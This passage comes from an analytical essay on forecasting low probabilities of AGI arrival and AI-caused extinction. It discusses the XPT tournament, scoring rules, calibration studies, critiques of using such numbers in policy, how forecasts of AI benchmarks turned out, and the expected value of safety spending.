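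Superforecasters should be harder to sway because they work with probabilities all the time, and an employee of the institute expected the effect to be smaller for them and for experts. A reader pointed out that the effect could be much smaller and still matter. If a change of format lowered superforecasters' answers only a thousandfold, that drop would still be much larger than most of the disagreements between them and the experts. When Karger gave the interview, his team hadn't tried the experiment on superforecasters or experts.

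Examples can also make an answer more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After Karger told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to one in 70,000. He believed the true figure was around one in 50,000, so a single example reduced her error from a factor of at least 20 to a factor of 1.4. But she knew enough about stings and lightning to compare them, and nobody has similar knowledge about the end of humanity.

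Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, had already described the institute's plans to find out whether skilled forecasters' tiny probabilities contradict each other, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the right answer. One reason was a dispute over whether society should treat a 0.000001% risk of catastrophe as though it were 0.001% if forecasters can't tell the two apart. A reader replied that forecasters probably err mostly by overestimating, because 0.001% already feels like the bottom of the scale and people choose it for events that are far less likely.

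By 2024, Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, was leading a large experiment on ways to ask people for low probabilities. Researchers can grade answers about lightning or falling fridges because they know roughly how many people these kill. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others, though Karger warned that this might not hold up.

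### How often people are wrong when they feel certain

The best-known laboratory evidence on extreme confidence is *Knowing with Certainty*, a 1977 paper by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein. In one experiment, participants decided which of two causes of death was more common in the United States and gave the odds that they were right. They were right about 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and only about 85–90% of the time when they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and a million to 1. In another experiment, participants were still far too confident after hearing a 20-minute lecture on how odds work. Most of those who had the chance to bet money on their answers were willing to do so.

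The 1977 study shows that a person who feels million-to-one confidence can be wrong one time in ten. But the participants were answering general-knowledge questions, some with surprising answers, rather than making forecasts, and they had no practice or feedback. Forecasters in a three-year geopolitical tournament did much better. They were overconfident by only about 3%, although the problem was worse among their most confident forecasts. The 1977 study is a good reason not to accept a feeling of certainty as support for a one-in-a-million probability, but its error rate can't be applied to a forecast about AGI.

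### How many cases a check needs

To check a probability directly, a researcher needs many similar cases. If each of n independent cases has a probability p of producing an event, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If n cases pass without an event, the 95% upper bound on the probability p of an event in each case is about 3/n. If p were any higher, a run of n cases without an event would have less than a 5% chance of happening. Showing at this level that p is no higher than 1% therefore takes about 300 cases without an event, while one in a thousand takes about 3,000 and one in a million takes about 3 million. If one event does occur, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the one-in-a-million claim needs nearly 5 million cases.

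Some dangers provide enough cases to check a very small probability. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues put the annual risk of death in the United States at one in 3.5 million for terrorist attacks, one in 8 million for floods and one in 9 million for earthquakes. Each of the country's hundreds of millions of residents adds another case every year.

Each year provides at most one observation of whether AGI arrives. If all the years since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 were alike, nearly 70 years without AGI would rule out only yearly probabilities above about 4.3%. That limit is more than twice the 1.7% implied by the expert panel's forecast. A probability of one in a million for a whole century averages one in 100 million a year, about 4 million times lower than the limit. The years also haven't been alike, since researchers have far more money and computing power now than in 1956.

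Researchers can check a forecaster instead of a single forecast, by collecting hundreds of events to which the forecaster gave 1% and counting how many happened. This works only if the events are independent. Three hundred forecasts about AI might all depend on whether progress continues at its current speed. If it slows down, perhaps none of the events will happen, and if it speeds up, dozens might. In that case, a forecaster with a perfect score may have been right only about the speed of progress.

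In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about rare changes over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise can therefore help with forecasting rare events decades away, but we can't assume it will help on a particular subject.

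### What scoring rules reward

A scoring rule grades a forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score, in the version used here, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A lower score is better under both rules.

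| Forecast | Brier score if nothing happens | Brier score if the event happens | Logarithmic score if nothing happens | Logarithmic score if the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0101 | 4.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 9.2 |
| One in a million | 0.000000000001 | 0.999998 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |

If the event doesn't happen, all three forecasters get nearly perfect scores under either rule. If it does happen, the forecaster who said 0.01% gets a Brier score only 2% worse than that of the forecaster who said 1%, but a logarithmic score twice as bad. To catch up with the forecaster who said 1%, the forecaster who said 0.01% then needs about 463 questions on which the event doesn't happen under the logarithmic rule, and about 197 under the Brier rule. A forecaster who said 0% would get an infinitely bad logarithmic score and could never catch up.

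Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argued that track records can't show who exaggerates tiny risks. They imagined two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. To be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better, a judge would need around 100 million forecasts from each under the logarithmic scoring rule and around a trillion under the Brier rule.

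These enormous numbers depend on the two forecasters answering different questions, so that most of the difference between their scores comes from luck. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and roughly a thousand of those would be enough to tell the forecasters apart under either rule. Someone who gives 1% to events with a one-in-a-million chance would be even easier to detect, since about 300 independent cases without an event would already look suspicious. The conclusion still holds for AI catastrophes, even though the numbers behind it are too high, because this kind of exaggeration can be detected only where there are many rare events to forecast.

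Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that scoring rules push estimates upwards. A forecaster who finds 1% and one in a million equally believable gets the best expected score by reporting their average, about 0.5%, or 5,000 times the lower figure. But the formula for model error gives the same answer, and 0.5% is the right number to use in an expected-value calculation. The incentive is a problem mainly for readers who assume the forecaster has ruled out much lower probabilities.

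### Rewarding forecasts about 2100

No scoring rule can reward people now for accurate forecasts about 2100. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already named slow feedback as one reason ordinary forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly. The XPT used reciprocal scoring instead. Participants gave their own forecasts and then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The organisers rewarded predictions that came close to those groups' answers, which the participants couldn't see. If a careful group tends to get near the truth, participants can best predict its answer by trying to work out the truth themselves.

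Karger and his colleagues tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, using short-term questions whose answers they could check. A third of the participants had no incentive, a third earned money for accuracy, and a third earned money for predicting what a set of superforecasters would say. The last two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the first.

Reciprocal scoring works only if the group being predicted has some grasp of the truth. Karger gave the example that people paid to predict a random New Yorker's answer on a complicated subject might all say 50%. If superforecasters shared a mistaken view of AI, the method would reward participants for copying the mistake, and the test on short-range questions couldn't reveal this. Narayanan and Kapoor added that the XPT's medians are now public, so participants in any future tournament could earn a good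 score by repeating them with small changes.

The XPT's headline figures come from participants' own forecasts, not from their predictions of what others would forecast. The table shows the median probabilities of extinction caused by AI.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Hadshar reports that the fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores gave a median of 0.088% by 2100, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute found the same pattern for every source of catastrophe it asked about. This pattern is weak evidence that the lower estimates are right. The best forecasters may see less danger, but people who already agreed with the superforecasters' low figures would also have found those figures easier to predict.

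The superforecasters' median of 0.0001% for AI-caused extinction by 2030 is exactly one in a million, but it provides very little information about when AGI will arrive. Their median for AGI by 2030 was 1%. If only AGI could cause such an extinction, the two medians imply a one in 10,000 chance of extinction by 2030 given that AGI arrives by then. For 2100, the same division gives about one in 200 (0.38% divided by 74.8%). These figures are rough because different numbers of people answered the two questions. They suggest that superforecasters thought AGI was unlikely to arrive by 2030 and thought it much less likely still that it would then kill everyone within a few years.

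The question may have described an outcome too extreme for people to picture. It defined extinction as no more than about 5,000 people being left. One of Morris's readers calculated that this requires the death of 99.99994% of the population, and suspected that many forecasters were imagining a loss of between 99% and 99.99%.

The forecasts on this question can be scored only if humanity survives until 2030. In that case, the superforecasters will have a better logarithmic score than the experts by 0.0002, which is the difference in score between giving 50% and 49.99% to an event that then happens.

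### The argument against using these numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI have no basis that a government could defend to the public. They begin with a hypothetical claim that aliens have an 80% chance of landing within ten years. People would want to see the evidence for that claim, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a probability of extinction should also be backed by evidence.

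People usually estimate a risk from past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of records might change the answer by about 20%. Geopolitical events are harder to classify, but there have been other wars and broken treaties to compare them with. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that none of these helps to show whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

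A reliable theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often much larger ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No comparable theory connects AI research to human extinction. Some people have tried to predict how much computing power AGI will need from that of the brain, but the assumption that the two are related is much less reliable than the physics of asteroids, and the prediction doesn't address whether people would keep control of AGI.

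Forecasters are then left with personal judgement. Among the XPT's AI experts, the middle half of the estimates for 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 0.12% or less. Participants wrote detailed reasons, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought these were mostly speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent AI. A good record on other subjects doesn't settle who is right, since skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI. The XPT's own record doesn't settle it either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts performed equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

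They also suspected that the estimates were too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about human extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

They concluded that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that a ban on openly released AI models would do this. They didn't object to forecasts of extinction as academic work, and they accepted that companies and other private decision-makers might find them useful.

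### How far the argument applies to arrival dates

Forecasts of AGI's arrival have a somewhat better basis than forecasts of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor approved of forecasting AI milestones, such as results on particular tests or effects on the economy, because these happen often enough for forecasters to build a record. But they thought AGI was too vague to be a good milestone. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

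Their objections to weak comparisons and weak theories still apply to much of the work on arrival dates, including Davidson's comparison classes and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's use of the brain to estimate running costs. The objection about track records applies to very small probabilities of arrival but not to larger ones. Someone who gives 30% to many different AI milestones will soon find out whether 30% was about right. But an estimate of one in a million for AGI this century could be thousands of times too low and still look accurate for decades.

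Their political argument is weaker outside government. A company deciding whether to start a thirty-year project doesn't have to justify its estimate to every reasonable citizen. It still needs an estimate, and a bad one will cost it money.

Forecasters reply that people make decisions about rare events all the time, and that these decisions depend on a probability even if nobody states it. A government that spends nothing on a danger is acting as though the danger were too unlikely to be worth the cost. Karger accepted that the large effects of question format are a reason for more uncertainty, and suggested that anyone using the XPT's figures in a model allow a wider range around them. But he thought the figures were the best set of reference forecasts anyone had collected from people who disagree.

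There is also some evidence that vaguer language would be worse. Jeffrey Friedman, who has studied the precision of geopolitical forecasts with Barbara Mellers and others, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that exact numbers improved accuracy most for very rare events such as mass atrocities. Such events are still common compared with one-in-a-million events, so his finding supports distinguishing 1% from 3% more than distinguishing one in a million from one in a billion.

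Karger and his critics both cite Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%. For Narayanan and Kapoor, this showed that people interpret the same number very differently, so they doubted that numbers help experts convey how serious a risk is. But if Khan had only said she was optimistic, listeners would not have known she meant 15%, so giving a number exposed the misunderstanding even though it was probably a poor estimate.

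A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary. Yet the essay said that they were unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it doesn't reduce the risk, and someone who thinks the danger falls on everybody could reasonably put the burden on the companies that create that danger.

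The two sides are closer to agreeing on what to do. Karger thought that people whose estimates differ tenfold might still agree on measures such as making AI companies liable for harm. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. The same reader asked them to check that those policies would also be good enough if the risk were high.

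## How low-probability forecasts about AI have turned out

The XPT's participants also made forecasts about the near future, and by mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. One question was when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the best secondary-school mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. In 2022, the superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, and the AI experts had given it 8.6%.

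Both groups also underestimated how well language models would do on three benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual result on each benchmark.

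| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

These results support only the conclusion that, in 2022, skilled forecasters gave too little weight to rapid progress on tests with clear right answers, and that superforecasters gave it less weight than experts did. None of the four questions was about AGI. Olympiad problems are short and self-contained, and the people who set them already know the solutions, whereas most jobs involve long tasks with no answer key. A forecaster could have badly underestimated progress on the Olympiad and still be right that AGI is decades away. But a low estimate for AGI can no longer be justified by the claim that machines cannot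 do difficult mathematics.

### How much a surprise should shift trust

One surprise can't prove that 2.3% was a bad forecast, but it does tell us something about which group to trust. Suppose we think that one of the two groups is the better guide to AI progress, but we don't know which. After an event, the odds in favour of the experts change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (experts' probability of what happened ÷ superforecasters' probability of what happened).

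The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. For the Olympiad it is 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7. If we trusted both groups equally before, the odds that the experts are the better guide are now 3.7 to 1, a probability of about 79%. If we had started 80% confident in the superforecasters because of their record on other subjects, we should now be close to undecided.

If no AI system had reached gold by the end of 2025, the result would have favoured the superforecasters by a ratio of 97.7/91.4, or 1.07, which would have raised trust in them only from 50% to 52%. It would take about 20 independent questions like this one, in which the event didn't happen, to offset the one gold result.

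The four results are almost certainly not independent, because the same larger models and better training methods raised scores on all of them. Multiplying their likelihood ratios, which is correct only for independent results, therefore makes the combined evidence look more decisive than it is. The product is about 65, which would turn equal trust into more than 98% confidence in the experts.

At the other extreme, Olympiad gold might have been possible only if language models also did surprisingly well on the three benchmarks. The probability of all four results would then equal the probability of gold, which was 2.3% for one group and 8.6% for the other. The ratio would still be 3.7, and the three benchmarks would add nothing. The right figure lies between 3.7 and 65, depending on how closely each group thought the questions were connected. That can't be worked out from the four separate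 probabilities.

### The other questions

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

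Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of the participants.

Individual participants did no better than the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that these rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that then didn't happen. Always predicting no change earns a nearly perfect score on such questions and requires no knowledge of the subject. Similarly, a forecast that AGI won't arrive within the year has been correct every year since 1956, and will remain correct until the year AGI arrives.

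Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend rule. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, had already noted that political experts did worse than crude extrapolation in a long-term study, and that progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy had been impressively regular. Trends may therefore be a better guide to test scores than to the date of a single breakthrough.

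The institute also hoped to learn whether people who forecast the near future well have different views about the long-term future. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The Olympiad result therefore gives little reason to adopt the experts' higher estimates of extinction risk, even though it supports their view of AI progress.

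### Forecasts of scores since 2022

Other forecasters had underestimated benchmark results before the XPT's participants did. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts for several benchmarks, including MATH. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the results were far above what most forecasters had thought likely. Forecasts on Hypermind, a prediction platform, were the furthest below the results. The mistake was avoidable, since Steinhardt himself and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated.

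Later forecasts cover more subjects. The table shows predicted quantities, not probabilities. The first two rows come from the institute's expert panel, and the others from a survey by the AI Digest, an online publication, whose results appear in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

| Quantity | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems, in 2026 | 14% (experts) | At least 33% |
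| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics, 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems, 2025 (a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs, 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks, 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
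| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks, 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem, 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% |

A predicted score of 14% is a best guess at the share of problems an AI system will solve, not a probability. An expert who made that guess might still have thought a score of 33% quite possible. So, unlike for the Olympiad, we can't calculate a likelihood ratio from it.

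The programming result is also less dramatic than it looks because, as a reader pointed out, the test set had only 15 problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that experts had not expected a score of 33% until the end of 2030, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed in December 2025. GPT-5.2 did so by solving five problems. The four best earlier systems had solved one each, and three different problems between them.

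The AI Digest's 421 respondents came closer on most benchmarks. They followed AI closely, and half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. But they overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, which shows that forecasts of AI scores can also be too high.

The respondents who expected such machines by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected later dates did slightly better, though possibly by chance, so one year of results couldn't show which group's dates were more credible. Epoch AI adds that a person can expect high scores and still expect AGI to take decades, if that person thinks benchmarks measure progress towards it poorly.

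Benjamin Todd, who joined the expert panel in August 2025, recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists expected. AI systems had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd had often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one in case the faster one didn't last, but it did. Hedging this way is usually sensible, and it may explain why so many careful people made the same mistake.

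Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. This somewhat supports people who give AGI a low probability because they expect AI to change the economy slowly even when its test results are impressive.

### Forecasts of probabilities since 2022

Fewer of the later questions asked for probabilities, and the most striking one isn't fully settled. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey of the institute's panel, asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are open questions in mathematics that each carry a $1 million prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave 60% by 2040. A year after the survey, OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes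 problem, which concerns the equations that describe fluid flow.

If the yearly chance of a solution was constant until one was found, the experts' 60% implied a chance of about 6% in the first year. Experts who expected AI to keep improving would have given the first year less than that. Todd had given 7% by the end of 2027. He also notes that AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. Mathematicians may take years to confirm the proof, so it is too early to count this as a confirmed surprise. If the proof holds, it will be evidence against the low estimates, but it will partly overlap with the evidence from the Olympiad and FrontierMath.

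The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Only the 30% forecast was below 50%, and it is not very surprising when an event with a 30% chance happens.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that its expert panel gave a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario for AI by 2030. The survey had actually asked what share of panellists would choose that scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality, so the figure wasn't the probability of the scenario. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose it might personally give it almost no chance. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the wording after readers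 objected.

Superforecasters sometimes expect faster progress than experts and the public do. The panel also predicted when an AI system would beat a group of superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives median forecasts of 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2033 from the public. In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several models from superforecasters.

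Even if AI systems match superforecasters, they haven't beaten them, so the question remains open. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, replied in *Not So Fast* that the human results all came from one exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer different questions. Many superforecasters had given early dates because they thought the test favoured machines.

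### Predictions that came too early

Many predictions of human-level AI have also failed. In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They could not do so by 1985, and a forecaster who had given Simon's prediction a 1% chance would have looked wise. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some dating back to the 1950s. More than a third of the predicted dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'.

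That pattern suggests that many forecasters chose dates near enough to be interesting but too far off to be checked soon. This is a good reason to distrust a confident date. It is weaker evidence that AGI is very hard to build, because the failure of these predictions adds little to the fact that decades have passed without AGI. A forecaster who has already lowered their estimate to account for those decades, as Davidson's formula does, shouldn't lower it again for each failed prediction.

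By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five well-known, more recent predictions and counted four as misses. Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and Dario Amodei expected it to write 90% of code by 2025. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The only success was a prediction that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

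A forecast that misses its date can still be close. Todd reports that what company leaders expected within six months mostly happened within six to 18 months. That delay hardly matters in a thirty-year plan, though it matters a great deal to someone planning for next year.

Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, lengthened his timelines in May 2025 and lowered his probability of superhuman coders by 2027, according to AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025). In early 2026, he and Daniel Kokotajlo moved their dates for an automated coder earlier. Their scenario had one AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. Todd adds that AI progress overall has been 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. A forecast can therefore overestimate the pace of AI progress while underestimating revenue.

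The largest study of forecasting accuracy gives some support to people who expect less from AI. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that researchers at Tel Aviv University analysed about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms, covering 12 subject areas and periods from hours to years. The forecasts were accurate on average, but according to *מחקר מאוניברסיטת תל אביב* (בליזובסקי, 2026), they gave too high a probability to events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and too low a probability to events in elections.

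This seems to contradict the XPT's results on AI, but the difference may come from the kind of question. Many questions on forecasting platforms are about whether a specific event, such as a product launch, will happen by a deadline, and such events are often late. The XPT's benchmark questions were about how far a rapidly rising score would go. A question about the arrival of AGI resembles both kinds, since it has a deadline but also depends on trends that have moved faster than most forecasters expected.

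### Why famous mistakes can't give an error rate

People who argue against low-probability forecasts often cite Rutherford's dismissal of nuclear power and Wilbur Wright's prediction that human flight was fifty years away. Wright's prediction is more relevant because it was about when people would fly, not whether they could. He also made this large error while working on the problem himself.

We don't know how often experts are wrong when they confidently claim that a technology will not arrive soon, because nobody has counted the claims that proved right. Suppose we know of ten such claims that were wrong. If experts made 20 in total, they were wrong half the time, but if they made 10,000, they were wrong one time in a thousand. However many wrong claims we found, we would still need the total to calculate the error rate.

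Lists of failed promises have the same fault. By its own account, AI Forecast Ledger records the "loudest" public predictions, and bold claims by famous people are probably wrong more often than quieter ones. Its one-in-five success rate therefore doesn't apply to AI forecasts in general.

The XPT avoids most of this problem because the organisers chose the questions in 2022, before anyone knew the answers, and the institute analysed all 38 that had resolved. Its results are therefore better evidence than a much longer list of anecdotes. Readers can still reintroduce the problem if they consider only some of the questions, such as the one about the Olympiad, and overlook others, such as the one about the price of hydrogen.

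### What the answer in 2030 can show

The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while the XPT's five AI experts gave 9%. This question is in the next group to resolve. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that the organisers promised prizes for accuracy on the 2030 questions, so participants had some reason to take them seriously.

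If Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, the likelihood ratio will be 9 to 1 in favour of the AI experts over the superforecasters, and someone who had trusted both groups equally should then be 90% confident in the experts. The ratio would be 10,000 to 1 in favour of the superforecasters over a forecaster who had given a probability of one in a million.

If he doesn't, trust in the superforecasters will rise much less. The likelihood ratio will be 99/91, or about 1.09, which raises trust in them from 50% to 52%. Against someone who had given 30%, the ratio would be 1.4, and trust in the superforecasters would rise from 50% to 59%. Against someone who had given one in a million, the ratio would be 1.01 in that person's favour. Another few years without AGI would therefore be modest evidence against the forecasters who gave the highest probabilities, and would barely help in choosing between 1%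 and one in a million.

The result will also depend on whether one philosopher, Bostrom, judges that AGI exists. He might say it does because of a system that most companies can't use to replace their staff, or say it doesn't even though a system can do most office work. In either case, the forecast would resolve without settling whether AGI exists by the stricter definitions other forecasters use. The superforecasters also gave their 1% before ChatGPT came out, so the outcome will be little evidence of how well they forecast now.

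Other XPT questions that resolve in 2030 should help more, because they are about quantities, so the size of each forecast's error can be measured. These quantities include the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, US spending on computer research, and the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services. By then, the institute will also be able to check whether the people who forecast best over eight years hold different views about the rest of the century, which it could not learn from the first 38 questions.

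## Paying now to prepare for an unlikely arrival

People have to pay for a precaution against AGI before they know whether AGI will arrive. The expected benefit depends on four quantities:

expected benefit = P(AGI arrives in the window) × P(catastrophe, given AGI) × share of that risk removed × value at stake

The benefit is proportional to the probability of arrival, so a probability ten times smaller makes the benefit ten times smaller. Whether the precaution is still worth its cost depends on the other three factors.

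Suppose AGI would have a 1% chance of causing human extinction, extinction would kill the 8 billion people now alive, and a $1 billion research programme would remove 1% of that risk. Hadshar reports some support for the 1% chance of extinction. In the survey after the XPT, superforecasters gave a median of 1% for extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070, while experts gave 6%. If AGI were certain to arrive, the programme would save 800,000 lives on average (8 billion × 1% × 1%). The table shows that number multiplied by several probabilities of arrival.

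| Probability of AGI | Who gave it | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Expert panel, by 2039 | 160,000 | $6,250 |
| 1% | XPT superforecasters, by 2030 | 8,000 | $125,000 |
| 0.4% | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, by 2043 | 3,200 | About $310,000 |
| One in a million | The 2015 commenter, this century | 0.8 | $1.25 billion |

These forecasters had different windows and definitions in mind, and the 0.4% includes requirements that a dangerous AI might not have to meet.

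US agencies would judge whether $310,000 per life is a good price by comparing it with the value of a statistical life. They estimate this value from what people will pay for a slightly lower risk of death, or the extra pay they want for a slightly higher one. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. At that value, the programme's expected benefit equals its cost if the probability is about one in 11,000. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate is more than 40 times higher than this break-even probability, and the commenter's is about 90 times lower.

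If the US government counts only 330 million Americans instead of 8 billion people, the break-even probability rises to about 0.21%. At a probability of 0.4%, the programme's expected benefit would still exceed its cost, but would be less than twice that cost.

### The share of the risk that money removes

The weakest input is the assumption that $1 billion removes 1% of the danger. Forecasters estimating AGI's arrival can draw on surveys and past failures, but nobody has seen a safety programme reduce the danger from AGI, because AGI has not been built. The next table changes only this share of the danger removed, and counts all 8 billion people.

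| Share of the danger removed | Break-even probability of AGI | Expected lives saved at 0.4% | Cost per life at 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 114,000 | 32,000 | $31,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 11,000 | 3,200 | $310,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,100 | 320 | $3.1 million |
| 0.01% | 1 in 110 | 32 | $31 million |
| 0.001% | 1 in 11 | 3.2 | $310 million |

At a 0.4% chance of AGI, the programme is worth its cost if it removes more than about 0.02% of the danger, but at a one-in-a-million chance it would have to remove 88%. Two people who agree on 0.4% can still disagree about whether the programme is worth its cost, because one thinks it would remove 0.1% of the danger and the other thinks 0.01%, and neither has data to support their estimate.

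### Bostrom's 10^54 life-years

All of these break-even points fall enormously if we count the people who might live in the future. Nick Bostrom estimated that the future could hold 10^52 human lives of 100 years each if people learn to travel between solar systems and to run copies of human brains on computers. He argued from this that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth more than almost anything else.

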